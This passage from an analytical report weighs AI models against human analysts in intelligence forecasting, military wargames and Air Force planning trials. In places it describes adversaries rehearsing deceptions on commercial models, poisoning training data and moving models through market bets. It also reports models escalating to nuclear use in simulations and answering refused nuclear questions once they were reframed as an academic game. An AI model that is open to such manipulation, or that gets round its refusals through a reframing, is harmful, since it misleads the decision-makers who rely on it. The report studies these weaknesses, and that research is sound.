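This measure exaggerates shared mistakes because every forecaster's error is calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two people each give 100 events a 70% chance, and 70 of them happen. Their errors are identical on every question, even though neither has misjudged anything. Spiro's models also had no access to news and may have learned some outcomes in training. Dropping the 27% of questions where this looked likely left the correlation at 0.78.

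In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with access to research. They compared Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open OpenAI model on 113 questions that Metaculus had settled between May and July 2025. They work at Mantic, a London forecasting company that had trained the OpenAI model further on forecasting questions. Mantic has also worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

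Gemini, GPT-5 and Kimi made very similar forecasts. Grok and Mantic's model differed more from the rest. Aitchison and colleagues scored all 101 allowed ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The best combination used two forecasts from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it was the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1 points.

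The gains are small and have no error bars, and Aitchison and colleagues picked the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which inflates the result. The models also seem to have worked from the same prepared research, which would have made their forecasts more alike. Still, the study suggests that an agency should choose a second model based on how much its forecasts differ from the first model's, and that extra training can create some of that difference.

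Giving the models different evidence may help too. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which groups of different models forecast better after discussing a question, but groups of copies of one model did not. Giving each model its own part of the evidence also reduced herding. An agency could do this with little effort by giving one model the intercepts and another the imagery, but neither model could then detect a pattern that appears only when both sources are read together.

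### People on the same test

Analysts in one agency also share schooling, sources and office culture. Before choosing them over a second model, the agency should ask how closely their errors match one another. There is less evidence on this for analysts than for models.

Spiro cites a 2014 psychology paper for the usual correlation between individual people's errors, 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that models' errors are three to five times as correlated. The comparison is not like for like, because skilled people forecasting the same yes-or-no events would also share the outcome, which would probably put their correlation on Spiro's measure well above 0.3.

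Separate groups of experts can make similar errors. During the pandemic, 28 models contributed to a joint forecast of COVID-19 cases for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), averaging them would have improved accuracy by 97% if their errors had been unrelated and unbiased. The actual gain was 34%, because the models fell into a few families whose members made nearly the same errors. Crowds can also share biases. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that about a million forecasts on four platforms were sound overall but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

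The correlation between people and models matters most for an AI-free channel, and Spiro offers a rough first look at it. He compared how far the models and the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of "yes" in five subject areas, using questions that closed before ChatGPT appeared, when the crowd could hardly have consulted a chatbot. In geopolitics, the crowd overestimated by 6.8 points and the models by 7.4. In technology, both overestimated by 25 points. In health, the models were 12 points too high and the crowd was slightly too low. Across the five areas, the crowd's and the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87.

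Five areas is a small sample, and the technology figure for people comes from only 16 questions. But the explanation is plausible, because the models learned from text written by people. A human-only cell may therefore share a model's general tendencies, such as overestimating how much will happen, even if its members have never used a model.

After ChatGPT's launch the resemblance disappeared, and the crowd underestimated by 6.5 points on 19 geopolitical questions. People may have learned to correct for the bias, or the change may be noise. Spiro also checked whether the crowd had drifted towards the models' answers on 179 questions that were open before and after the launch. It had moved slightly closer to them, but no more than would be expected from both moving towards the truth. His test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it is weak evidence on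 whether people's forecasts remain independent.

### Combining people and models

There is an exact rule for what averaging does to forecasts, which Aitchison and colleagues set out:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the group's mean

Suppose the staff put the chance of an attack at 80%, a second group says 40%, and the attack comes. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. Each forecast is 0.2 from the mean of 60%, a squared distance of 0.04, so the mean forecast has a squared error of 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. That is lower than the average of the two groups' errors but much higher than the staff's error alone.

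Whether averaging a second group's forecasts with the staff's improves accuracy over many questions depends on how accurate the second group is and how strongly its errors correlate with the staff's. If errors average zero and both forecasts count equally, a correlation of 0.77 means that averaging helps only if the second group's squared error is less than about 27% larger than the staff's. At a correlation of 0.3, averaging can still help when the second group's squared error is about twice as large. A mediocre human-only group could therefore be worth including even where a mediocre second model that resembles the first would make the forecast less accurate.

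Experiments that combine people and models have mixed results. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and models ranked business ventures before anyone knew how they would turn out. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the real outcomes, but the correlation fell to 0.67 when the researchers averaged that ranking with the best person's. Pairing the model with another strong one raised the correlation to 0.77, a gain too small to be statistically significant. The comparison is a little unfair to averaging, because an agency wouldn't know beforehand which forecaster would be best.

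A language model can also combine forecasts. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) used one to weigh the forecasts of economists in a European Central Bank survey. The model's combined forecast beat a simple average on growth one year ahead, but not on inflation.

People who consult a model while forecasting become more accurate. The survey of forecasting agents cites a preregistered experiment in which this held even when the researchers told the assistant to be overconfident. An agency could let its analysts use models but have them record a few forecasts before consulting one, to measure how much independence they lose by using the models.

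### The 2026 tournaments

AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants answered questions such as what the price of oil would be and whether an American state would restrict data centres. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

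The cup was not a test of the world's best forecasters. It also gave points to whoever was closest for longest, which favours an entrant that can revise every forecast daily.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points a question. In spring 2026, on questions about events up to May, they trailed by 1.25 points, with a margin of error that includes a small lead for the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points by the summer, which is indistinguishable from a tie. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so adding more models made the team's forecasts worse overall. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

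The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark comparing AI with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), reached a similar view in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says its client work has not shown AI to be their equal, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but they had that lead in 2025 and no longer do.

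The human forecasters in these results probably used AI, so the results are weaker evidence about an AI-free channel than they seem. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Forecasters who gave it up would presumably do worse, but no published tournament appears to have measured how much worse.

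The questions also differ from those a leader asks in a crisis, such as whether the neighbour will attack if he mobilises and what will happen if he doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts interviewed there thought it was still behind the top superforecasters but expected gradual improvement, and they were preparing a better test.

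### When each kind of diversity is better

For routine questions with public evidence and a deadline, a second model family is a better choice than a human-only channel. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. In a crisis, the time matters more than the money. An agency can rerun several models whenever a new report arrives, while a human-only cell might manage one update a day.

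People have an advantage when the evidence is not yet in writing. A diplomat who has just met the defence minister knows how he looked when someone mentioned the border, and that information is unavailable to every model family unless she writes it down. People also have an advantage when very recent changes contradict the published record, though a model with good access to news will narrow this gap.

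The case for a human-only channel is clearer when an adversary is deliberately deceiving analysts. Foreign intelligence services can buy access to most commercial models and rehearse a deception on them. They could adjust fake troop movements or planted articles until Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT all classify the activity as an exercise, then use that version. They cannot rehearse on a small cell of analysts whose names they don't know. Ghanem also points out that inputs built to fool one model often fool others of the same lineage, and that poisoned public data can reach every model trained on it.

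Good Judgment argues that AI models that follow prediction market prices will change their forecasts when those prices move. If so, someone could also shift several models at once by placing large bets in a thinly traded market. Good Judgment has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but an agency can easily check for this one by hiding market prices from its models and seeing how far their forecasts change.

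People can be fooled too, as Curveball showed. In an outage, people who can work unaided have the advantage only if every vendor's models fail at once.

### What an agency would have to measure

To compare a human-only group with a second model family, an agency most needs to know how many of its staff's errors the group catches that the model misses. Public studies can't provide this number because it depends on the agency's own analysts, sources and subjects. The agency could measure it by having its staff, the second model and the human-only group separately answer the same scorable questions.

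Suppose they answer 200 yes-or-no questions and the staff get 30 wrong. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Second model family | Human-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Staff errors caught, out of 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Wrong objections, out of 170 correct staff answers | 10 | 40 |
| Share of objections that were right | 38% | 23% |

The people catch twice as many errors as the second model, but their objections are wrong more often, so a leader would find the model's objections easier to trust. If both caught four of the same errors, the model alone caught two and the people alone caught eight. The agency would probably run the second model anyway because it costs so little, so it would have to decide whether those eight errors justify a cell. At the superforecasters' price of $10,000 a question, 200 questions would cost $2 million, or $250,000 for each extra error caught.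 That is very little to pay to catch an error that could start a war, though it is a lot for a forecast of oil prices.

Even this test would leave doubt, because two equally good channels would still produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two by chance about one time in nine. An agency would need several hundred more questions to be confident, and they would have to be new, because models may have seen the answers to old ones and analysts will remember them.

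The result would also become outdated. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, and a new model could resemble the staff's thinking more or less than the one it replaces. The human-only group would have to answer a sample of routine questions every month so that the agency could repeat the comparison.

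## Wargames with human and language-model adversaries

Leaders in a crisis often ask conditional questions, such as how a neighbouring state will respond if their own country mobilises. Military staffs have long explored such questions in wargames, in which some players make decisions for their own side and others for the adversary. A human red cell or a language model can play the adversary.

### What a model changes

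Suppose planners facing a neighbour's massing army propose to move two brigades forward. A human red cell considers the move as the neighbour's general staff would and announces a reply, perhaps sabotage of the railway the brigades need. The planners adjust, and the exchange continues for several rounds. Afterwards the red cell can explain what would have deterred it, which may be more useful than its moves.

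Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, note that realistic opponents require experienced people, long preparation and constant attention from instructors, so schools often use scripted enemies instead and officers learn to beat the script. Garinet and Murphy want AI to supply more varied opponents for officer training, with instructors still in charge.

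A language model playing the adversary needs only a description of the adversary and the situation, and it replies quickly. A staff can therefore run the same crisis fifty times, or change one sentence of the briefing and rerun it. Human players remember how the last game ended, and few agencies could assemble fifty new teams. But someone still has to write the scenario. Staff at George Mason University spent months preparing a Taiwan game in which the AI team was an unmodified chatbot.

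### The Taiwan game

The university's National Security Institute ran that game in December 2023 with its Mercatus Center. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how two teams each played the deputies of the US National Security Council, who prepare recommendations for the president. One team was nine people, several of them former officials. The other was GPT-4, which played all nine deputies by job title and then combined their views. Institute staff played China and answered each team separately.

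The crisis, set in 2026, began when a US destroyer, the USS Barry, broke down near the Taiwan Strait and Chinese vessels surrounded it. A helicopter sent to help turned back under small-arms fire. The game had three turns of about 40 minutes each.

| Turn | Situation | Human team | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese ships surround the Barry | Reach the ship, using limited lethal force if nothing less works | Fire only if directly threatened; seek high-level talks |
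| 2 | China demands that US forces leave, threatens trade routes and jams communications | Stay; threaten to escort merchant ships; order a deniable cyber operation against the jamming | Strengthen Taiwan's cyber defences; sanction some Chinese commanders; restrict some trade |
| 3 | China stops electronics exports and moves troops near the Kinmen and Matsu islands; a laser disables a US satellite | Impose sweeping sanctions; begin escorts; call an attack on a US satellite an act of war | Raise military readiness near the islands; condemn China in international forums; track the debris from a satellite that China shot down |

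China backed down against the human team, moving its forces away from Kinmen and Matsu, two small island groups that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast. Against GPT-4, it invaded the islands, even though GPT-4 had prepared for a rapid response there, and kept up its blockade to prepare for an attack on Taiwan itself. The human team had decided that nobody could defend the islands and told China only that taking them would be a serious escalation. According to the institute's review, the China players had already judged from earlier turns how willing each team was to fight, and GPT-4 changed too late to alter their view.

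Each team played only once, so the results don't establish that firmness works or that the model was too timid. Another China team might have responded to the escorts by sinking a ship. The China players were Americans, and Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that they may have assumed Beijing would react as Washington would. The China players were also not fully separated from the human team's discussions. If they overheard former officials agreeing to run a blockade, they had better evidence of resolve than GPT-4's lists could give them.

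GPT-4 also ranked goals for only four of the nine deputies in the first turn, and the staff did not ask again because they wanted to keep the game realistic. It kept the safety of US personnel as its first priority throughout, even after the Barry was under way again, while the human players shifted their priority to keeping the strait open. Current models would probably complete the questionnaires, but that doesn't show they would change priorities at the right moment.

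### The Arctic game

In November 2025 the institute had the AI play the adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, which was already an old model. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard with a naval escort, and the allies had to decide whether it was a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

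The game had five turns, which Wolfe describes in one place as about a day in total and in another as about a day each. The allies had 30 minutes a turn to reach a majority consensus. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, though individual countries could still act. A gamemaster checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

The institute gave ChatGPT a scoring system for choosing its moves. The system assigned each Russian institution a weight, the largest going to the Putin regime, and events changed the weights slightly. For example, a use of force by NATO added 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight. Dangerous moves incurred an escalation penalty, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability in Russia. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia wrote down how plausible they had found the AI's performance, but nobody gave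 it a numerical score.

They found the pressure believable. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned Arctic crude exports, released staged footage that portrayed the boarding as aggression, and ordered deniable undersea operations. These moves divided the allies between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument.

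They found the AI's temperament less convincing. It never made a nuclear threat, never tried private leader-to-leader contact, and never overreacted. The Russia experts expected more volatility and brinkmanship. Some participants thought it increased the pressure whatever NATO did. Its operations also ran without the corruption, supply problems and false reporting that hamper real Russian ones.

Much of this came from the institute's instructions. The escalation penalty rewarded caution, and the list of institutions left out the GRU, the military intelligence service responsible for much of Russia's covert action. The attachés were largely playing against the institute's idea of Russia. A human red cell would also have its own idea of Russia, but its members could draw on experience that was not in their briefing, and planners could question them.

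One of the AI's legal claims shows why being able to ask matters. The AI cited the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. Wolfe counts this as a factual error, but also praises the AI for inventing a legal framework that forced the allies to debate how to rebut it, which probably refers to the same claim. A real Russian government might well cite a treaty that did not support it. ChatGPT's short rationales did not list the alternatives it had rejected, so nobody could tell whether the citation was a bluff or a mistake. Offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas was more clearly a mistake, since Russia exports none to Poland.

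### Experts and models in one scenario

The Taiwan game began as a scenario from Stanford University, where researchers had used a closely related scenario in a much larger comparison of human and model players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the president in a clash between a US carrier group and Chinese militia vessels. They also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams, playing 80 games in each set-up. The study is now mainly of historical interest because all three models are old.

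Across the game's two moves, teams could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let a new AI weapon select targets. These results were more mixed than those of the Taiwan game, in which GPT-4 was clearly more cautious than the human players.

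Small changes to the instructions affected the results. When the researchers included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Simulating a longer discussion among the players led to more aggressive choices.

When Lamparth and colleagues described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath, the models' choices did not change significantly. The simulated players also hardly ever disagreed, even when told to discuss the problem until they reached agreement. A red cell is supposed to play a particular leader, with his fears and rivals, so a model whose choices barely change with descriptions of character is poorly suited to the job. Researchers would have to repeat the test to know whether current models behave the same way.

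### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Newer models have played both sides of a nuclear crisis without human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times, and each model played itself once. In each of the 329 turns, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more escalatory one to represent accidents.

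In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic strike, an attack on the other country's homeland.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons (share of its games) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of a strategic threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
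| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when games had a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and usually won. It reached all-out war twice, both times after the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. The samples are small, and Payne notes that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, a staff that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it a restrained adversary.

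No model in any game chose any of the eight available actions that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Real leaders do give way, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. A simulated adversary that never concedes would mislead planners about whether threats or offers could work.

The design of the games probably encouraged some of this behaviour. The countries were fictional, and every game ended with a winner. The attacker's scenario in one game included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to threaten a strategic nuclear strike. In the Arctic game, by contrast, the instructions penalised escalation, and ChatGPT made no nuclear threats. An agency could have concluded that AI adversaries are reckless if it had seen only the first game, or too timid if it had seen only the Arctic one.

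### How much depends on the question

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, looked at single decisions instead of whole games. Experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording, then gave every version to each of eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

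The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Across five runs of the same question, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and at least four agreed in 67%. A staff that consults a model once therefore sees only one of several answers the model might have given. It would do better to run the model many times and look at the spread, provided nobody treats the proportions as the odds of what the real adversary will do.

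Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was the acting state. This could be a strength, since a red cell should play North Korea differently from France. But the scenarios left out present-day alliances, and Jensen and colleagues say they cannot judge from their design whether such differences are strategically appropriate. Three models chose nuclear options more often when added sentences said that the state's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response.

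Other 2026 experiments found that the wording of a prompt changes the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in a fictional war where only one side had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several also refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use but answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. In a game about Greenland from *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. Appeals to norms strongly reduced escalation.

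In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) found that across 90 simulated crises, Meta's LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, while Google's Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. By choosing a model to play the enemy, an agency therefore partly decides how brutal that enemy will be, perhaps without meaning to.

Human red cells also differ from one another, and the order in which they hear the facts probably affects them. Nobody can measure this as thoroughly in humans as in language models, because no agency could put thousands of slightly different questions to the same few people.

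### Whether a red cell predicts the adversary

There appears to be no accepted method for showing whether a human red cell or a model predicts an adversary better. Wolfe calls validating the accuracy of an AI adversary "inherently difficult", and the same is true of a human one. Neither George Mason game compared the red team's moves with anything China or Russia later did. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts, so they measured resemblance to American-style expert judgement, which can itself be wrong about Beijing.

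Expert ratings have a similar weakness, because experts call a move plausible when it fits what they already believe about the adversary. In the summer of 2023, Israeli intelligence officers would probably have given poor marks to a red team that played Hamas by sending thousands of fighters through the Gaza fence. One of them dismissed warnings of such a plan as imaginary. They would have preferred a red team that fired a few rockets and accepted a ceasefire.

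The evidence on human red teams and similar units comes from a handful of cases. Team B was mostly wrong about Soviet forces, while Central Command's red team and the head of Israel's control department were at least partly right. People mostly remember such units for their great successes and failures, so an accuracy rate cannot be calculated from these cases. These groups also did not play out a crisis move by move, as language models can now be used to do.

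Replaying history is one way to get more cases. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026), a preprint whose claims need independent checking, describes a system that played the adversary in 50 historical scenarios and compares its moves with what the real adversary did. A language model has probably read how those crises ended, so a good score could come from memory, as it could for human players who know the history.

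Future events would make a fairer test. Before an announced exercise or a new round of sanctions, a human cell and a model could each list the adversary's three most likely replies, with probabilities, and the agency could score both lists a month later. Dozens of such occasions arise every year. Good results might not carry over to a crisis, though. In one of Payne's deadline games, Gemini predicted on the final turn that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold because GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack that turn.

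Planners also want a red cell to find weaknesses in their plan, as well as to predict what the adversary will do. A proposal to sabotage a railway bridge can expose a weakness even if the adversary would never think of it, and planners can check whether the bridge is vulnerable without knowing anyone's intentions. For this purpose, a model that suggests forty attacks is useful if three of them reveal real gaps. The best argument for keeping people in the adversary's role is that they can explain their choices and that their picture of the enemy does not come from the model that helped write the plan.

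### Mixing people and models

A staff could instead let a model propose options while people play the adversary, and the Taiwan game gives some support for this. GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian preparations, a public communications strategy and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human team had considered. In debriefings, the human players said they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had raised them. This is weak evidence of what they would have done under time pressure, because it is easy to agree with a sensible idea after the game is over.

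The human team also had ideas that GPT-4 lacked. They remembered that the US Navy had escorted tankers during the conflict with Iran in the 1980s and proposed doing the same in the strait, which GPT-4 never recommended. If the deputies had started from GPT-4's list, which leaned towards diplomacy and defence, they might have spent their half hour choosing among its items and never thought of escorts. The game can't show whether this would have happened, because the human team did not see the list. Jaffer and Jones proposed a game that could help, with two human teams, only one of which has an AI assistant.

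Comparing one assisted team with one unassisted team would not be enough to detect narrowing, because the assisted team may well list more options. The loss would appear only across many teams. Suppose ten unassisted teams each list eight options and produce 40 different ones in total. Ten teams using the same model might each list twelve but produce only 25 different ones, because the model gives them all much the same suggestions. The government as a whole would then have considered fewer options, even though each assisted team would look better prepared.

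One precaution is to have people write down their own options before they see the model's. The human players in the Taiwan game already spent about ten minutes of each turn on surveys, so this need not take extra time. The staff could then record the source of each option and learn over several exercises whether the model's suggestions added to the players' ideas or replaced them.

Staff can reject a model's bad option in a minute, but a badly played adversary can distort a whole game without anyone noticing. In a real crisis, it therefore makes sense to have people play the adversary first, at least for the plan the leader prefers. A human red cell might manage only two or three rounds on that plan in an afternoon. Meanwhile, a model could run the alternatives dozens of times. After committing to its own moves, the red cell could check the model's results for any it had missed. Officer training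 is different because students learn from facing many opponents, and a mistake by one of them does little harm.

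## US Air Force planning trials and the time cost of human-only analysis

A human red cell that needs an afternoon for two or three rounds is of little use to a leader who has to decide within the hour. The US Air Force has published some of the few figures on how long military staff take to plan without AI, from its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials, which began in 2025. The crews planned air operations but did not have to judge what an adversary wanted, so the trials are better evidence about speed than about analysis.

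### How the trials worked

Each trial in 2025 took place over two weeks in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Software companies and a team of military programmers worked with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, to write tools for one step of planning. The Air Force then compared crews working alone with crews using the tools.

In DASH 1, crews decided which actions, such as attack or rescue, were possible and permitted for something they had found. They first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Because the software came second, practice probably explains some of the sevenfold gain in speed, though hardly all of it.

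DASH 2 covered the choice of weapon, and DASH 3 covered the whole plan of attack, including fuel, routes and supporting aircraft. A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, combined the three steps.

| Trial | People alone | Software, or people using it | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Software on a par with people |
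| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Officials disagree |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes for one task | Five or six tasks in that time | Not published |

### The disagreement over DASH 2

The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It reports that the tools produced 30 times as many options as the human teams, and that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

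Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the trials, was more cautious. The times and option counts in the table for DASH 2 come from him, but he also said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a tool that recommends an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that Captain Steven Mohan, a participating battle manager, also said the tools produced some inaccurate results.

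Both accounts may be accurate. Human crews make mistakes too, so software that matches them could still produce many bad options. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said a single correction would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, ten options would include seven valid ones, more than the three a human crew wrote, but someone would have to identify the three invalid ones. If each option takes a minute to check, checking ten takes ten minutes, more than half the time the software saved. Checking 300 options, roughly what the fastest tools produced for each problem, would take five hours.

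General Claude's numbers imply that the software was 120 times faster, but Ohlund told DefenseScoop it was 16 times faster. Ohlund's figure may include the time people took to choose, which would make it more useful.

### Why people did badly in DASH 3

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the widest gap between people and software. If crews working alone take 19 minutes and produce usable plans only half the time, a human-only group looks hard to justify.

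Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and kept them under pressure for an hour. People forgot some of the roughly 20 pages they were given to read beforehand. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The organisers also simulated the weather by hand, so the trial was a weak test of the kind of error General Claude had described.

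Some of these conditions would also hinder an AI-free cell, because real crises are unfamiliar and rushed too. A cell that trained only on familiar problems would probably do as badly as these crews did.

The releases do not report how often people and software failed on the same problem, which matters most for a second channel. The Air Force could probably work this out from its records. If the best tool really is right 97% of the time, a crew making its own plan could catch at most three bad plans in a hundred, and it would raise many mistaken objections. Having an experienced person check the software's plan makes more sense for this kind of work, since someone who knows the weapon would quickly notice the cloud.

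The 2026 trials have added little evidence on accuracy. The table's times for MASH come from one officer, Captain Adam Sochia. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports his comparison of his team's work with and without the tool. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports Ohlund as saying that the data analysis was still under way. Errors can compound when the steps are joined. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time, and an error in one spoils the result, the final plan is right only 73% of the time.

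In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley says the latest DASH trial used ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to the decisions a leader makes in a crisis, but the release gives no times or error rates.

### The pace of the campaign against Iran

The 2026 American air campaign against Iran moved too fast for people to examine every target separately. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That was more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 38 days the campaign carried out 13,000 strikes, about one every four minutes.

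Suppose a human-only cell had four people on duty day and night, and each took 16 minutes to check a target. The cell could check 360 targets a day, which is close to the campaign's average but only about a third of the first day's list. Sixteen minutes is also very little time to find out who lives in a building. The cell could instead check a random sample of 50 targets in a little over three hours, and the commander would learn roughly how often the list was wrong. It could do little else to help choose targets at the campaign's pace. Its members would be more useful before the campaign, on questions such as how Iran would retaliate.

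Assessments move more slowly than target lists because machine output that takes seconds may still wait hours or days for approval. An AI-free cell can work during that wait. If the staff's draft takes 20 minutes and coordination takes six hours, a cell that starts when the staff does has more than six hours to reach its own view. But agencies are trying to shorten the wait. A commentator in The Cipher Brief imagines an ambassador getting a validated assessment in the 30 minutes before a meeting, and says elements of this already exist. If agencies succeed, the cell will more often finish last.

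### How much time different crises allow

By a rough estimate, a four-person human-only cell would need about three hours to answer a new question if its members divided the reading, and more than five if each read everything. This assumes 40 relevant reports that take five minutes each to read, an hour to discuss the evidence and another to write a page. One person would need three hours and 20 minutes to read all the reports. Four people could divide them and finish in 50 minutes, but then nobody would have read everything.

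| Time to decide | Example | What a human-only cell could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Soviet false missile alarm, 1983 | Only judgements written beforehand |
| Hours | Reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | A short answer to one question, if people are on duty |
| Days | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A full assessment with daily updates |
| Weeks | Russian build-up around Ukraine, 2021–22 | Several assessments, with some evidence of its own |

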